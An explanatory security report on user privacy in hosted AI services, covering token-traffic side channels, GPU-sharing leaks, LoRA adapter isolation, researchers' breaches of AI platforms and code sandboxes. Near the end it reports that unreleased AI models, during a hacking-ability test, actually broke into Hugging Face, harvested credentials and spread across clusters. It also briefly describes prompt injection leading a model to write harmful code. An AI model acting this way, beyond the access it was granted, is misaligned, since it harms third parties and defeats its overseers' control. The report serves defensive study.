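Watching the same person for longer also helps the observer. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks about money laundering in every conversation. With the same detector, a user who triggers one alert has about a 2% chance of being that person. If the next conversation triggers another alert, the chance rises to 80%. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which they may not be. Someone who often asks about tax law might trigger repeated false alarms.

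### What did the providers change?

Weiss and colleagues began warning companies in February 2024, and most fixed their services within a month. Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. Cloudflare added a field called "p" to each streamed message and filled it with a random number of characters. It did the same in AI Gateway, which forwards requests to other providers.

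After McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack in June 2025, OpenAI added a similar field called "obfuscation" in August, and Microsoft copied it on Azure in October. Mistral added its own "p" field in September, and xAI also fixed the problem in August. Some other providers declined to act or never answered.

Random filler uses extra bandwidth. In Cloudflare's published seven-token sample, the filler averages 19 characters per token, which makes a message of about 95 bytes roughly a fifth larger, not counting the field's label. In McDonald and Bar Or's test of GPT-4o mini on Azure, filler reduced the detector's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

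Microsoft no longer considers the attack on Azure a practical risk. That seems reasonable for rare topics. In the main test, the same model scored 93.4% without filler, but its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. Better classifiers could change this, because results for GPT-4o on Azure improved as the researchers collected more data.

Sending tokens in groups adds no filler but makes the text appear less smoothly. At 34 tokens per second, the speed each customer got in Cloudflare's busy Kimi K2.6 deployment, the first token in a group of five would wait about 0.12 seconds for the others. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but the detector's score on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably for other reasons. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent an average of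 4.4 tokens per message, but the detector still scored 99% on them.

Providers can also insert fake packets, which multiplies traffic by two to three but does not delay the answer. The fake packets reduced the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%.

Microsoft advises users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, turn off streaming where possible, or use a VPN, which encrypts their traffic and sends it through another company's servers. A VPN makes it harder for someone on the same Wi-Fi to single out the AI traffic, but the VPN company can observe the packets instead.

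### What gets through the defences?

Padding protects only the connection where the provider applies it. Many chatbots run on a developer's server that calls a model provider's API. The server receives the padded or grouped answer, extracts the text and often sends it to the user's browser token by token, without padding. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that popular web frameworks did not support padding, so most developers would have to build it themselves. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used both padding and grouping on their own websites, while DeepSeek's website used neither.

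The researchers tried to identify which of ten medical or ten legal topics a conversation covered. They first used packet sizes and the number of tokens that arrived together, then only that number, which padding does not hide.

| Service | Sizes and counts: medical / legal | Counts only: medical / legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | 98% / 93% | 73% / 55% |
| DeepSeek's API | 94% / 89% | 73% / 54% |
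| GPT-4o's API | 73% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92% / 89% | 11% / 11% |

For GPT-4o, using the counts worked no better than guessing, so padding the sizes should stop this attack. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, and its answers arrive in uneven bursts like those from speculative decoding. Padding does not hide these bursts. Zhang and colleagues report that Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) had recovered about 70% of topics from similar bursts.

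The figures for GPT-4o's API may overstate the current risk. The researchers worked out some of the packet patterns from the text of the replies, which would not include the filler that OpenAI began adding in the same year.

NetEcho also tries to recover the whole conversation, including the prompt:

1. The attacker has many conversations with the same application and records their traffic.
2. A search model finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
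3. A local language model writes a likely answer, choosing only tokens that fit the observed lengths.
4. A reasoning model guesses the prompt that led to this answer.
5. The attacker sends the guess to the application and compares the new traffic with the victim's. The better matches become examples for the next round.

Three rounds on 1,200 conversations required about $55 in API fees and 150 hours of GPU time. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count an attempt as successful if the recovered conversation is at least 50% similar to the original.

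That threshold was easy to reach for the medical prompts because they all followed a similar pattern. The examples retrieved in step 2 already had a similarity of 0.94 to the victim's prompt, and the rest of the attack hardly improved on this. For legal prompts, similarity rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58, which is still far from the exact wording.

The attack did much better on the answers. For legal answers from the chatbot built on GPT-4o, character-by-character similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.86. This is strong evidence that unpadded token lengths can reveal much of an answer's text if the attacker knows what kind of documents the application handles.

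### Agents leave larger patterns

Software agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they search the web, run code and create files. An agent that generates an image may send a short description, pause, then transfer a large file. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% accuracy in identifying which of 50 agents someone was using and 94.1% accuracy in recognising five kinds of agent activity.

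The researchers then used people's choice of agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups they belonged to, making three guesses per person. One of the guesses was right 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where AI is common, and 58.9% of the time for simulated users across all occupations. Three random guesses would include the right group about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. For 49 real people, the result was 69.1%, but those guesses were based on which agents people said they preferred. An observer who first has to identify the agents from traffic may do worse.

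For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 conversations with ten open models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. Using only the traffic from the answers, a classifier identified which of six kinds of request a user had made with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The prompts in this test were new to the classifier, but the observer knew which model was in use and every request belonged to one of the six kinds. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, which includes many other kinds of request.

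About 85% of the time, the classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a group of agents was doing. With traffic from just one agent, its accuracy was 67% to 78%, depending on how the group was organised. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier had trained on groups organised differently.

Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes, though they did not test padding directly. The classifier still identified 54% to 59% of the tasks from the timing and order of the agents' messages. To hide timing and order as well, a provider would have to delay messages or send fake ones.

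## How well are customers separated when they share a GPU or a base model?

Some customers rent time on a GPU and run their own programs on it, for example to serve a model that the provider does not offer. Others just want their own fine-tuned version of a common model, and a provider can serve many of these from one copy of that model.

### Four ways to share a GPU

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that this provides no memory or fault isolation, so one customer's program may take memory that other customers' programs need, or crash and cause them to crash too. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends the method for programs that often leave the GPU idle, such as inference services waiting for requests.

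NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. Slides from OLCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre, describe its isolation as limited on older GPUs. From the Volta generation onwards, the hardware keeps the memory of up to 48 programs separate. A newer MPS feature called MLOPart divides the GPU into partitions, but NVIDIA says this does not strictly isolate their memory or performance.

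Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each has its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers and connections to memory, so overloading one instance does not slow down the others. A crash also stays within its instance. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), which demonstrated attacks between GPUs, suggested this kind of partitioning as a defence.

A provider can also give each customer's virtual machine a whole GPU.

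| Method | What is separate | What customers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the processors | GPU memory, caches, bandwidth and the effects of a crash |
| MPS | Memory, on Volta and later GPUs | Caches and bandwidth |
| MIG | Processors, memory, L2 cache, bandwidth and crashes | Some address-translation hardware and often the driver |
| Whole GPU | Everything on the GPU | The host machine and sometimes the links between GPUs |

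MIG works best for small models. If seven customers split an 80-gigabyte GPU, each gets at most about 11 gigabytes, but a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter needs 14.

### What do MIG partitions still share?

Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical memory addresses. It keeps recent translations in a cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers reverse-engineered the A100 and H100 and found that all MIG instances share the last level of this cache. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has a co-author at NVIDIA, takes this sharing as given and proposes ways to use the shared entries more fully, which made programs 30.2% faster on average.

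The researchers used the TLB to build a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs signal to each other through something they share. One program either fills the TLB or leaves it alone, and the other times its own memory accesses to tell which the first did. The survey reports 81 kilobits per second for a similar channel, but that was measured under MPS, not between MIG instances.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, measured two other channels between MIG instances on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU with a conventional processor. The GPU can use the processor's memory directly. Once a program has read a page there 256 times, the machine moves the page to the GPU's faster memory. All MIG instances share the counters that track these reads, and there are only enough counters for about 360 to 380 pages.

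The sending program signals a 1 by reading enough pages to push the receiver's page out of the counters, which keeps that page from moving. It signals a 0 by staying idle. The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when the programs used two groups of counters. At the slower rate, a 32-byte encryption key takes 0.03 seconds to send, while the 14 gigabytes of a small model would take about five months. But the attacker first needs a program inside the victim's instance that can read the data and send it.

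A side channel is more worrying because the victim does not have to cooperate. Containers on the GH200 share the driver that moves memory pages, and a neighbour's activity can delay it. By timing these delays, an attacker could identify with 94% accuracy which of 20 language models a neighbour was running. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their classifier on one cloud and tested it on another, accuracy was 72%, still far above the 5% from chance.

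They also estimated the number of tokens that Google's small Gemma 3 1B model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The test used only 20 prompts, one at a time, and relied on the signal that appears when the victim's program shuts down. A commercial server keeps its model loaded and processes many requests together, so this method would probably not work there without major changes.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak was coarse and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that their attack does not need a shared link. They recommend separate counters for each instance and a driver that does not let one customer delay another. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each customer a separate driver, but it does not support the GH200's type of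 processor.

A customer who has a whole GPU can still leak information if it is linked to someone else's. Zhang and Marquez (2025), in *NVBleed*, sent more than 70 kilobits per second between two GPUs by creating congestion on NVLink, with an error rate of 4.78%. On Google Cloud, they could also identify, from another virtual machine, which character a victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 88%.

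None of these experiments recovered the text of a prompt from another MIG instance or another customer's GPU. Other known problems at chip level include data left over in GPU memory and GPUThor, an attack that flips bits in memory. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that GPUThor can give an attacker full control of the host.

### Why the container is often the weaker boundary

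Customers who run their own programs on a shared GPU usually do so in containers. All the containers on a machine share the host's operating system kernel, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects them to the GPU. The toolkit runs with full privileges on the host while it handles files supplied by the customer. A bug in the toolkit may therefore give a customer control of the whole machine, even if MIG has divided the GPU correctly.

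In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found such a mistake after setting out to study whether a shared GPU could expose other customers' models, prompts or training data. They found so many possible ways to attack the toolkit that they set the GPU research aside.

The bug, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition. The toolkit checked certain file paths in the customer's container before using them, and a malicious container could change where a path led between the check and the use. The toolkit then gave the container access to the host's entire file system, which an attacker could use to take over the host. Wiz estimated that the bug affected more than 35% of cloud environments. The danger was greatest at AI providers that let customers run their own containers, because anyone with an account could supply a malicious one.

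NVIDIA released a fix within four weeks of the report, but it was incomplete, and users needed a further update, version 1.17.4. In a later technical account, Wiz reported that the attack worked at several cloud providers and, in some cases, could compromise an entire cluster of machines shared by several customers. It also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly, although taking over the host was harder there.

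In May 2025, Wiz reported another way out of the container, CVE-2025-23266. The toolkit ran a helper program with full privileges on the host, and that program accepted settings from the customer's container image. An attacker could use those settings to run code outside the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a malicious image with a build file of only three lines. The flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

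Similar bugs are still being reported. *CVE-2026-24260* (1 July 2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another race condition in the toolkit and scores it 8.5. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the bug affects versions up to 1.19.0 and might let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Neither entry specifically describes a container escape.

These container escapes are much more serious for customers' privacy than the covert channels between MIG instances. An attacker who controls the host can read prompts, models and access keys directly, without inferring them from timing. Wiz advises providers to add at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine for each customer. An attacker who escapes from a container then reaches only a virtual machine that no other customer uses.

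But virtual machines can fail too. On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that an attacker had broken into its data centre in Gwangju through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), the attacker reached a container, and malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) reports that some customers' virtual servers on those hypervisors had communicated with outside addresses.

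The NHN Cloud incident was a real intrusion, unlike Wiz's research demonstrations. The first attempt was on 29 November. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data when it made its announcement, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*. The company has not said which driver or flaw was involved, so it is unclear whether the attack involved the bugs Wiz found.

### How do many customers share one base model?

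A customer who wants a fine-tuned model often does not need to run any programs. The provider can keep one copy of a base model on the GPU and add a small adapter for each customer. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix *W* and an input *x*, it calculates

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Here *W* is the shared part, and *A* and *B* are the customer's two small matrices. If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than *W*. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a median rank of 16 among 7,051 public adapters.

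An operator can add *BA* to *W* in advance, which adds no computation per token. But the merged copy serves only one adapter, so each customer needs a full set of weights. Punica and S-LoRA, two research systems from late 2023, keep the adapters separate so that customers can share a batch. The GPU calculates *Wx* for every request with the same weights, then looks up each request's *A* and *B* and adds *BAx*.

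Suppose the matrices are single numbers, *W* is 2, and two customers both send the input 3. The shared part of the output is 6 for both. If *BA* is 0.5 for one customer and −1 for the other, their adapters add 1.5 and −3, so the outputs are 7.5 and 3. If the two adapters were swapped, each customer would get the other's output, and neither would get an error message.

S-LoRA's tests included up to 2,000 adapters. Neither its code nor Punica's has been updated since the first half of 2024, but vLLM now supports adapters itself. vLLM uses GPU routines that its source code credits to Punica, and it removes the least recently used adapters when it runs out of room.

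### What if the server mixes up two adapters?

If the server looks up the wrong adapter, a customer gets answers from someone else's fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned models sometimes repeat their training data, so a law firm's adapter might reproduce wording from the firm's contracts. This failure is plausible, but there seem to be no public reports of it.

Prefix caching creates another opportunity for mix-ups. Adapters usually change the keys and values that the model calculates, so the same text produces a different KV cache under each adapter. Kliukovkin notes that a server cannot reuse a prefix cached under one adapter for another. The cache key therefore has to include the adapter's identity, for example in the hash of the first block:

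h₀ = H(adapter identity, tokens in block 0)

Two adapters then never share an entry unless their hashes collide.

If the cache key leaves out the adapter, a customer can receive an answer based partly on keys and values computed with another customer's adapter. The leak would be limited, because a match requires the same opening text, which the recipient has already sent. But the answer would be unreliable and might carry traces of the other adapter's behaviour. The customers could also use timing to detect each other's prompts, even though they use different adapters.

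Reusing an adapter's name or number can cause similar trouble. If a customer replaces an adapter but keeps its name, and the cache key contains only the name, the server may combine cache entries from the old version with weights from the new one. If the customer deletes the adapter and the server gives its number to another customer's adapter, the old entries could affect that customer's answers. Some training systems now produce new adapter versions continuously, which makes such mistakes more likely. A hash of the adapter's weights would be a safer identifier, since it changes with every version.

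### Who can load and use an adapter?

A LoRA adapter is a set of numbers applied to one request at a time. It cannot by itself copy data between requests, unlike the altered models that Küchler and colleagues built. A malicious adapter might still produce extreme values, which could change how another request's values are rounded on a server that uses one quantisation step for the whole batch. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with adapters.

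Operators still need to restrict permission to load adapters. Anyone who can replace an adapter can change what its users receive, and anyone who can load many can push out other customers' adapters. The server must also check that a customer is allowed to use the adapter named in a request. Otherwise, a customer who guesses a name could use a competitor's fine-tuned model.

Some servers choose the adapter when a request doesn't name one. *EdgeLoRA* (2025), a system for small devices, bases this choice on the prompt and on which adapters are already in memory. A service with several customers would have to limit the choice to each customer's own adapters. Otherwise, one customer's request could be processed with another's adapter just because it was already loaded.

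### Does loading time reveal another customer's activity?

If an adapter is not in GPU memory, the server has to load it before starting prefill. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) gives a loading time of 28 to 45 milliseconds for a rank-64 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model. In tests for *CaraServe* (2024), loading took up 10% of the average request's total time at three requests per second and 20% at nine.

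Loading an adapter can take much longer in image services. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports an average of 4.4 seconds over 27,415 loading operations. However, a service can hide this delay by loading the adapter while it does other work.

A customer might use the loading delay to find out whether someone else has recently used an adapter that they both have access to. If the reply starts quickly, the adapter was probably already loaded. As with prefix caching, each test interferes with later ones, because the customer's own request loads the adapter.

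The attacker could also learn something about private adapters they cannot use. They would fill the available space with their own adapters, wait, then check whether any had become slow to respond. A slow response would suggest that the server had removed that adapter to make room for someone else's. This method resembles the Prime+Probe attack on processor caches, but it would not show whose adapter had replaced the attacker's.

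Both attacks are plausible but apparently untested. A delay of 28 to 45 milliseconds is shorter than the gap of about 57 milliseconds that revealed a cached 619-token prompt in the April 2026 vLLM test. Queues on a busy server could easily hide the delay, and an operator with enough GPU memory might rarely remove adapters.

The result would also be less informative for popular adapters, which are likely to be in memory all the time. In Kliukovkin's count, 1% of public adapters received 30% of downloads. A quick response from a rarely used adapter would be a stronger sign that a particular customer is active. It is hard to estimate how often this happens because Kliukovkin found no public records of language-model traffic that identify each request's adapter.

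An operator could prevent the attack on private adapters by reserving GPU memory for each customer's adapters. That memory would go unused whenever the customer was inactive, and less would be left for KV caches.

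## How have researchers reached other customers' data on hosted AI platforms?

Many AI platforms let customers upload a model or program and run it on the platform's machines. Security researchers have used this to break into Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and DigitalOcean in much the same way. They ran their own code on the platform and used it to reach something that should be off limits to customers, such as an internal network or a machine's own credentials. From there, they could access systems that held other customers' models, prompts or passwords.

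Running their own code on a platform is usually the easy part for researchers. Training a model means running the customer's program, and a finished model can also contain a program. Many models are in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. Safetensors, the other common format, stores only data, but a platform that accepted only Safetensors would have to turn away customers who bring their own training scripts or software.

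### Hugging Face

In 2024, anyone could upload a model to Hugging Face and try it through the company's Inference API. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and flagged the dangerous ones, but it ran them anyway because many users still relied on the format. Wiz added its own code to a copy of GPT-2, an open model, and uploaded it privately. The code ran when Wiz sent the model a prompt.

Wiz's code ran in a container under Kubernetes, which starts containers and spreads them over a group of machines called a cluster. Hugging Face's cluster was on Amazon's cloud, where each machine has its own identity. Software on the machine can fetch the credentials for that identity from an internal address, the metadata service. A customer's container should not have access to this service, but a common default setting allows it. With the machine's credentials, Wiz could list the cluster's containers and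 read some of its stored secrets.

Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' models. It showed that the secrets would have let an attacker move further into the cluster, but gave no example of a model taken from another customer. Wiz recommended closing this route with a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service.

Wiz also tested Spaces, the Hugging Face service that hosts customers' apps. The container that ran a finished app was well isolated, but the machine that built the app could access an internal registry, a store of ready-to-run container images. Wiz could download or overwrite other customers' images in that registry, so an attacker could have planted code in another customer's app. Wiz worked with Hugging Face on the fixes and advised companies to require a login even for internal registries.

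### Replicate's shared queue

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate, which hosts models that customers package as containers. Wiz reported the attack to Replicate in January 2024. Replicate's containers were harder to escape than Hugging Face's. Wiz's container had no special rights on the host machine and no Kubernetes account.

However, Wiz's container shared a network with another container that had an open, unencrypted connection to Redis, the kind of data store involved in the 2023 ChatGPT leak. Wiz did not have the password Redis required, but the connection was already authenticated, so Wiz inserted its own commands into it.

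Replicate used this Redis server as a queue for many customers' requests. Each entry contained the prompt, the name of the model, some details about the user and an address to notify when the answer was ready. To avoid touching anyone else's data, Wiz sent a request from a second account of its own and changed the notification address to a server it controlled. That server received both the prompt and the answer, and could alter the answer. The same method would have worked on customers who had never uploaded a model.

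Replicate fixed the problem within 24 hours, according to nickstenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* on the company's blog. It encrypted all internal traffic and removed some of the model containers' network privileges.

The queue was still shared, though, and Wiz later got back into it. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, describes how they used the 2024 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to reach the host machine's files, where they found the Redis password. Encrypting the traffic didn't keep them out because they had the password. Separate queues for each customer, or passwords that opened only part of the queue, would have limited the damage from both attacks.

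The same flaw was exploitable at Paperspace, a GPU service owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean. The host machine there held powerful credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines. An attacker could have used these credentials to read customers' secrets, source code and models. Wiz worked with both companies to fix the problems.

### SAP AI Core

SAP, a German business software company, runs a service called AI Core for training and hosting models. Customers often give it credentials for their accounts at other cloud companies so it can fetch their data. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how an ordinary training job could reach those credentials.

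SAP barred these jobs from running with full administrator rights and used a proxy, a program that handles a container's network traffic, to keep them off the internal network. But SAP let customers choose which user account their job ran under, including the proxy's. The proxy's own traffic had to be exempt from its filter, so a job running under that account was exempt too.

Several systems on the internal network trusted anyone who could connect:

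- A logging service gave out the keys to its own storage, which held logs from SAP's services and from customers' jobs.
- Six file shares contained customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number.
- A server for installing software revealed passwords for SAP's internal registries. It also accepted new software from anyone, so Wiz could install a program with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

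As an administrator, Wiz could see the cloud keys that customers had stored. It tested this on its own account and retrieved its keys, in readable form, for Amazon's cloud, SAP's database service and the public registry Docker Hub. An attacker could have used another customer's keys to enter that customer's systems outside SAP.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one on 16 February and replaced the exposed secrets, but within twelve days Wiz had found two new flaws that let it bypass the fix. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz argues that getting past the proxy would have been a minor incident if the internal services had required a login.

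### Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and hosting models. Google runs each customer's models in a separate area that Google owns, called a tenant project. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has found several flaws in Vertex AI. Most of them exposed a customer's data to someone who had planted a model or program in that customer's account, but did not let one customer read another's data.

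Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two such flaws. In one, a customer's training job received an identity with access to all the storage and database tables in the customer's project. An employee who was allowed only to start training jobs could therefore read all of that data.

The second flaw involved a poisoned model that a data scientist might download from a public site and deploy on Vertex AI. In Unit 42's test, the model's code ran under an identity that could read every other model deployed in the project, including LoRA-style adapters that Google did not allow customers to export. The poisoned model's creator could have collected all of them. Google has fixed both flaws.

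Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar problem in Google's service for hosting AI agents. By default, an agent's identity could read all the files in the customer's cloud storage. It could also download private container images containing Google's own software. Changing those images might have let Unit 42 reach every customer who used them, but Google confirmed that other controls prevent this. Google updated its documentation and advised customers to replace the default identity with one that has only the rights the agent needs.

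### When a missing check is enough

One flaw in Vertex AI let an attacker reach another customer's data without first running any code on the platform. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) traced the flaw to a Python library that customers use to upload models.

The library first copies a model into a storage bucket, a named folder in Google's cloud. If the customer did not choose a bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud and project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it would send the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

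Google's systems collected the model from the bucket about 2.5 seconds later. In Hadad's test, an automatic program replaced the model with a malicious one after 1.4 seconds, leaving about a second to spare. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and sent out the credentials of the machine's service account. These gave access to other models in the same tenant project and revealed the names, but not the contents, of the victim's database tables. Even an attacker too slow to make the swap would have had a copy of the original model.

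The stolen credentials belonged to a service account with the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*, and the account could again read models from other deployments. Either Google's earlier fix had not covered this access, or the access had since returned.

The attack worked only if the victim had no default bucket in that region yet and did not specify another bucket. Hadad confirmed it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library and reported it on 5 March 2026. Google added a random value to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Customers need version 1.148.0 or later to get both fixes. Unit 42 saw no attacks that used the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

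An even simpler mistake affected Base44, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI model. The Hacker News reported in July 2025 that Wiz had found a way to register as a verified user of other people's private apps. An attacker needed only the app's ID, which was not secret. Base44's registration and email verification functions accepted the ID without checking whether the app's owner had invited the new user. Base44 has since fixed the flaw.

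Stronger containers or separate GPUs would not have helped, because Base44 would have treated the attacker as a legitimate user. The data an attacker could read would depend on the app. A private app for a company's staff might hold data far more sensitive than a typical prompt.

### Which layer failed?

| Failed layer | Platform | What went wrong | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
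| Container | Replicate, second attack | Flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | Password for the shared queue |
| Container | DigitalOcean Paperspace | Same flaw | Customers' secrets, code and models |
| Network | Replicate, first attack | Access to a neighbour's open connection | Customers' prompts and answers |
| Network | SAP AI Core | Jobs could run under an account exempt from the filter | Customers' files and cloud keys |
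| Cloud identity | Hugging Face Inference API | Customer code could fetch the machine's credentials | Secrets stored in the cluster |
| Cloud identity | Vertex AI training, models and agents | Default identities had too many rights | The same customer's data and models |
| Shared registry | Hugging Face Spaces | No limit to a customer's own images | Other customers' apps |
| Application authorisation | Vertex AI upload library | No check of who owned the bucket | The victim's model, then code running in the victim's deployment |
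| Application authorisation | Base44 | A public ID was enough to register | Other people's private apps |

Most of these attacks needed more than one mistake. Replicate's first leak, for example, required both a shared network and a shared queue, and the SAP leak required both internal services with no login and a gap in the filter.

Attackers escaped from a container in only two of the cases, using the same flaw both times. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would have made those two attacks much harder. It would have done less at SAP, where the customer's code stayed in its container but had too much network access, which a virtual machine alone would not have restricted. Platforms also have to limit what customers' code can connect to and which credentials it can obtain, and make internal systems verify who is making each request.

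### Were customers harmed?

The researchers stopped once they had shown that an attack was possible. At Replicate and SAP, Wiz demonstrated access with its own accounts, and Unit 42 worked in its own test projects. Their reports are good evidence of what an attacker could have reached, but not of whether anyone had already used the same flaws.

Wiz says that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP. A provider may find it hard to be sure of this. The commands in the first Replicate attack reached the Redis server over a neighbour's connection, so they would have looked like the neighbour's own. An attacker who only read data would also leave fewer traces than one who changed it.

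Readers also cannot tell from these cases how common such flaws are. The reports do not list platforms where the researchers looked and found nothing, and an untested platform may be worse than one in the table. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the worst case. Wiz warns, for instance, that attackers might reach "millions of private AI models", but it did not test access on anything like that scale. The flaws are well documented, though, and most of the companies involved changed their systems in response.

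In July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion that closely resembled the earlier research. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws to run code on a machine that processed uploads. The intruder gained control of that machine, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. It had found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or apps.

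The intruder at Hugging Face was an AI agent system. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own unreleased models had caused the incident during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. AI also helps people find such flaws. Hadad used a language model to search Google's library, and says that analysis that once took days is now much faster.

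Hugging Face fixed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so a serious warning reaches an engineer within minutes, any day of the week.

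## Are the sandboxes that run assistants' code separated between users?

Assistants run code because some answers are easier to calculate than to write out token by token. If a user uploads a spreadsheet of 50,000 orders and asks for the average value, the model writes a short program, the service runs it, and the model reads the result. Agents also write programs that call several other services in a row. Varda, Pai and Gupta of Cloudflare recommend this in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* because only the final output returns to the model, which saves tokens.

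The provider cannot trust these programs. On the platforms that Wiz attacked, a customer had to upload a model or start a training job to run code, but a ChatGPT user only has to ask. Hidden instructions in a document or web page can also trick the model into writing a harmful program, which security researchers call prompt injection. Providers therefore run the code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. They have to keep several things separate for each user:

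- Files, including uploads and results.
- Processes, so that one user's program cannot read or stop another's.
- Network connections, both to other sandboxes and to internal services.
- Credentials, such as the key to a user's mailbox.
- Leftover state, meaning anything that stays on disk or in memory after a session ends.

### Four kinds of boundary

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel bug that one container can exploit threatens all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

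gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then the host, but each intercepted call takes extra time.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few virtual devices. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known software for running them. To reach the host, an attacker has to escape from the program that runs the virtual machine.

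An isolate is an instance of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Many isolates can share one process, and V8 keeps them apart without a separate kernel for each. A bug in V8 may therefore expose one customer's data to another customer in the same process. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Cloudflare installs V8 fixes within hours, adds a second sandbox around the isolates and moves customers it considers risky away from others.

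| Boundary | What a flaw in it can expose | Start-up time and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host and every container on it | Hundreds of milliseconds, hundreds of megabytes |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, which the attacker must still break | A container's, plus a delay for each system call |
| Firecracker microVM | The host and its other microVMs | Fast enough to give every job its own |
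| V8 isolate | Other isolates in the same process | A few milliseconds, a few megabytes |

The figures for containers and isolates come from Varda and colleagues, whose post promotes isolates. The judgement on Firecracker's speed comes from *Tracekit Box*, which uses it.

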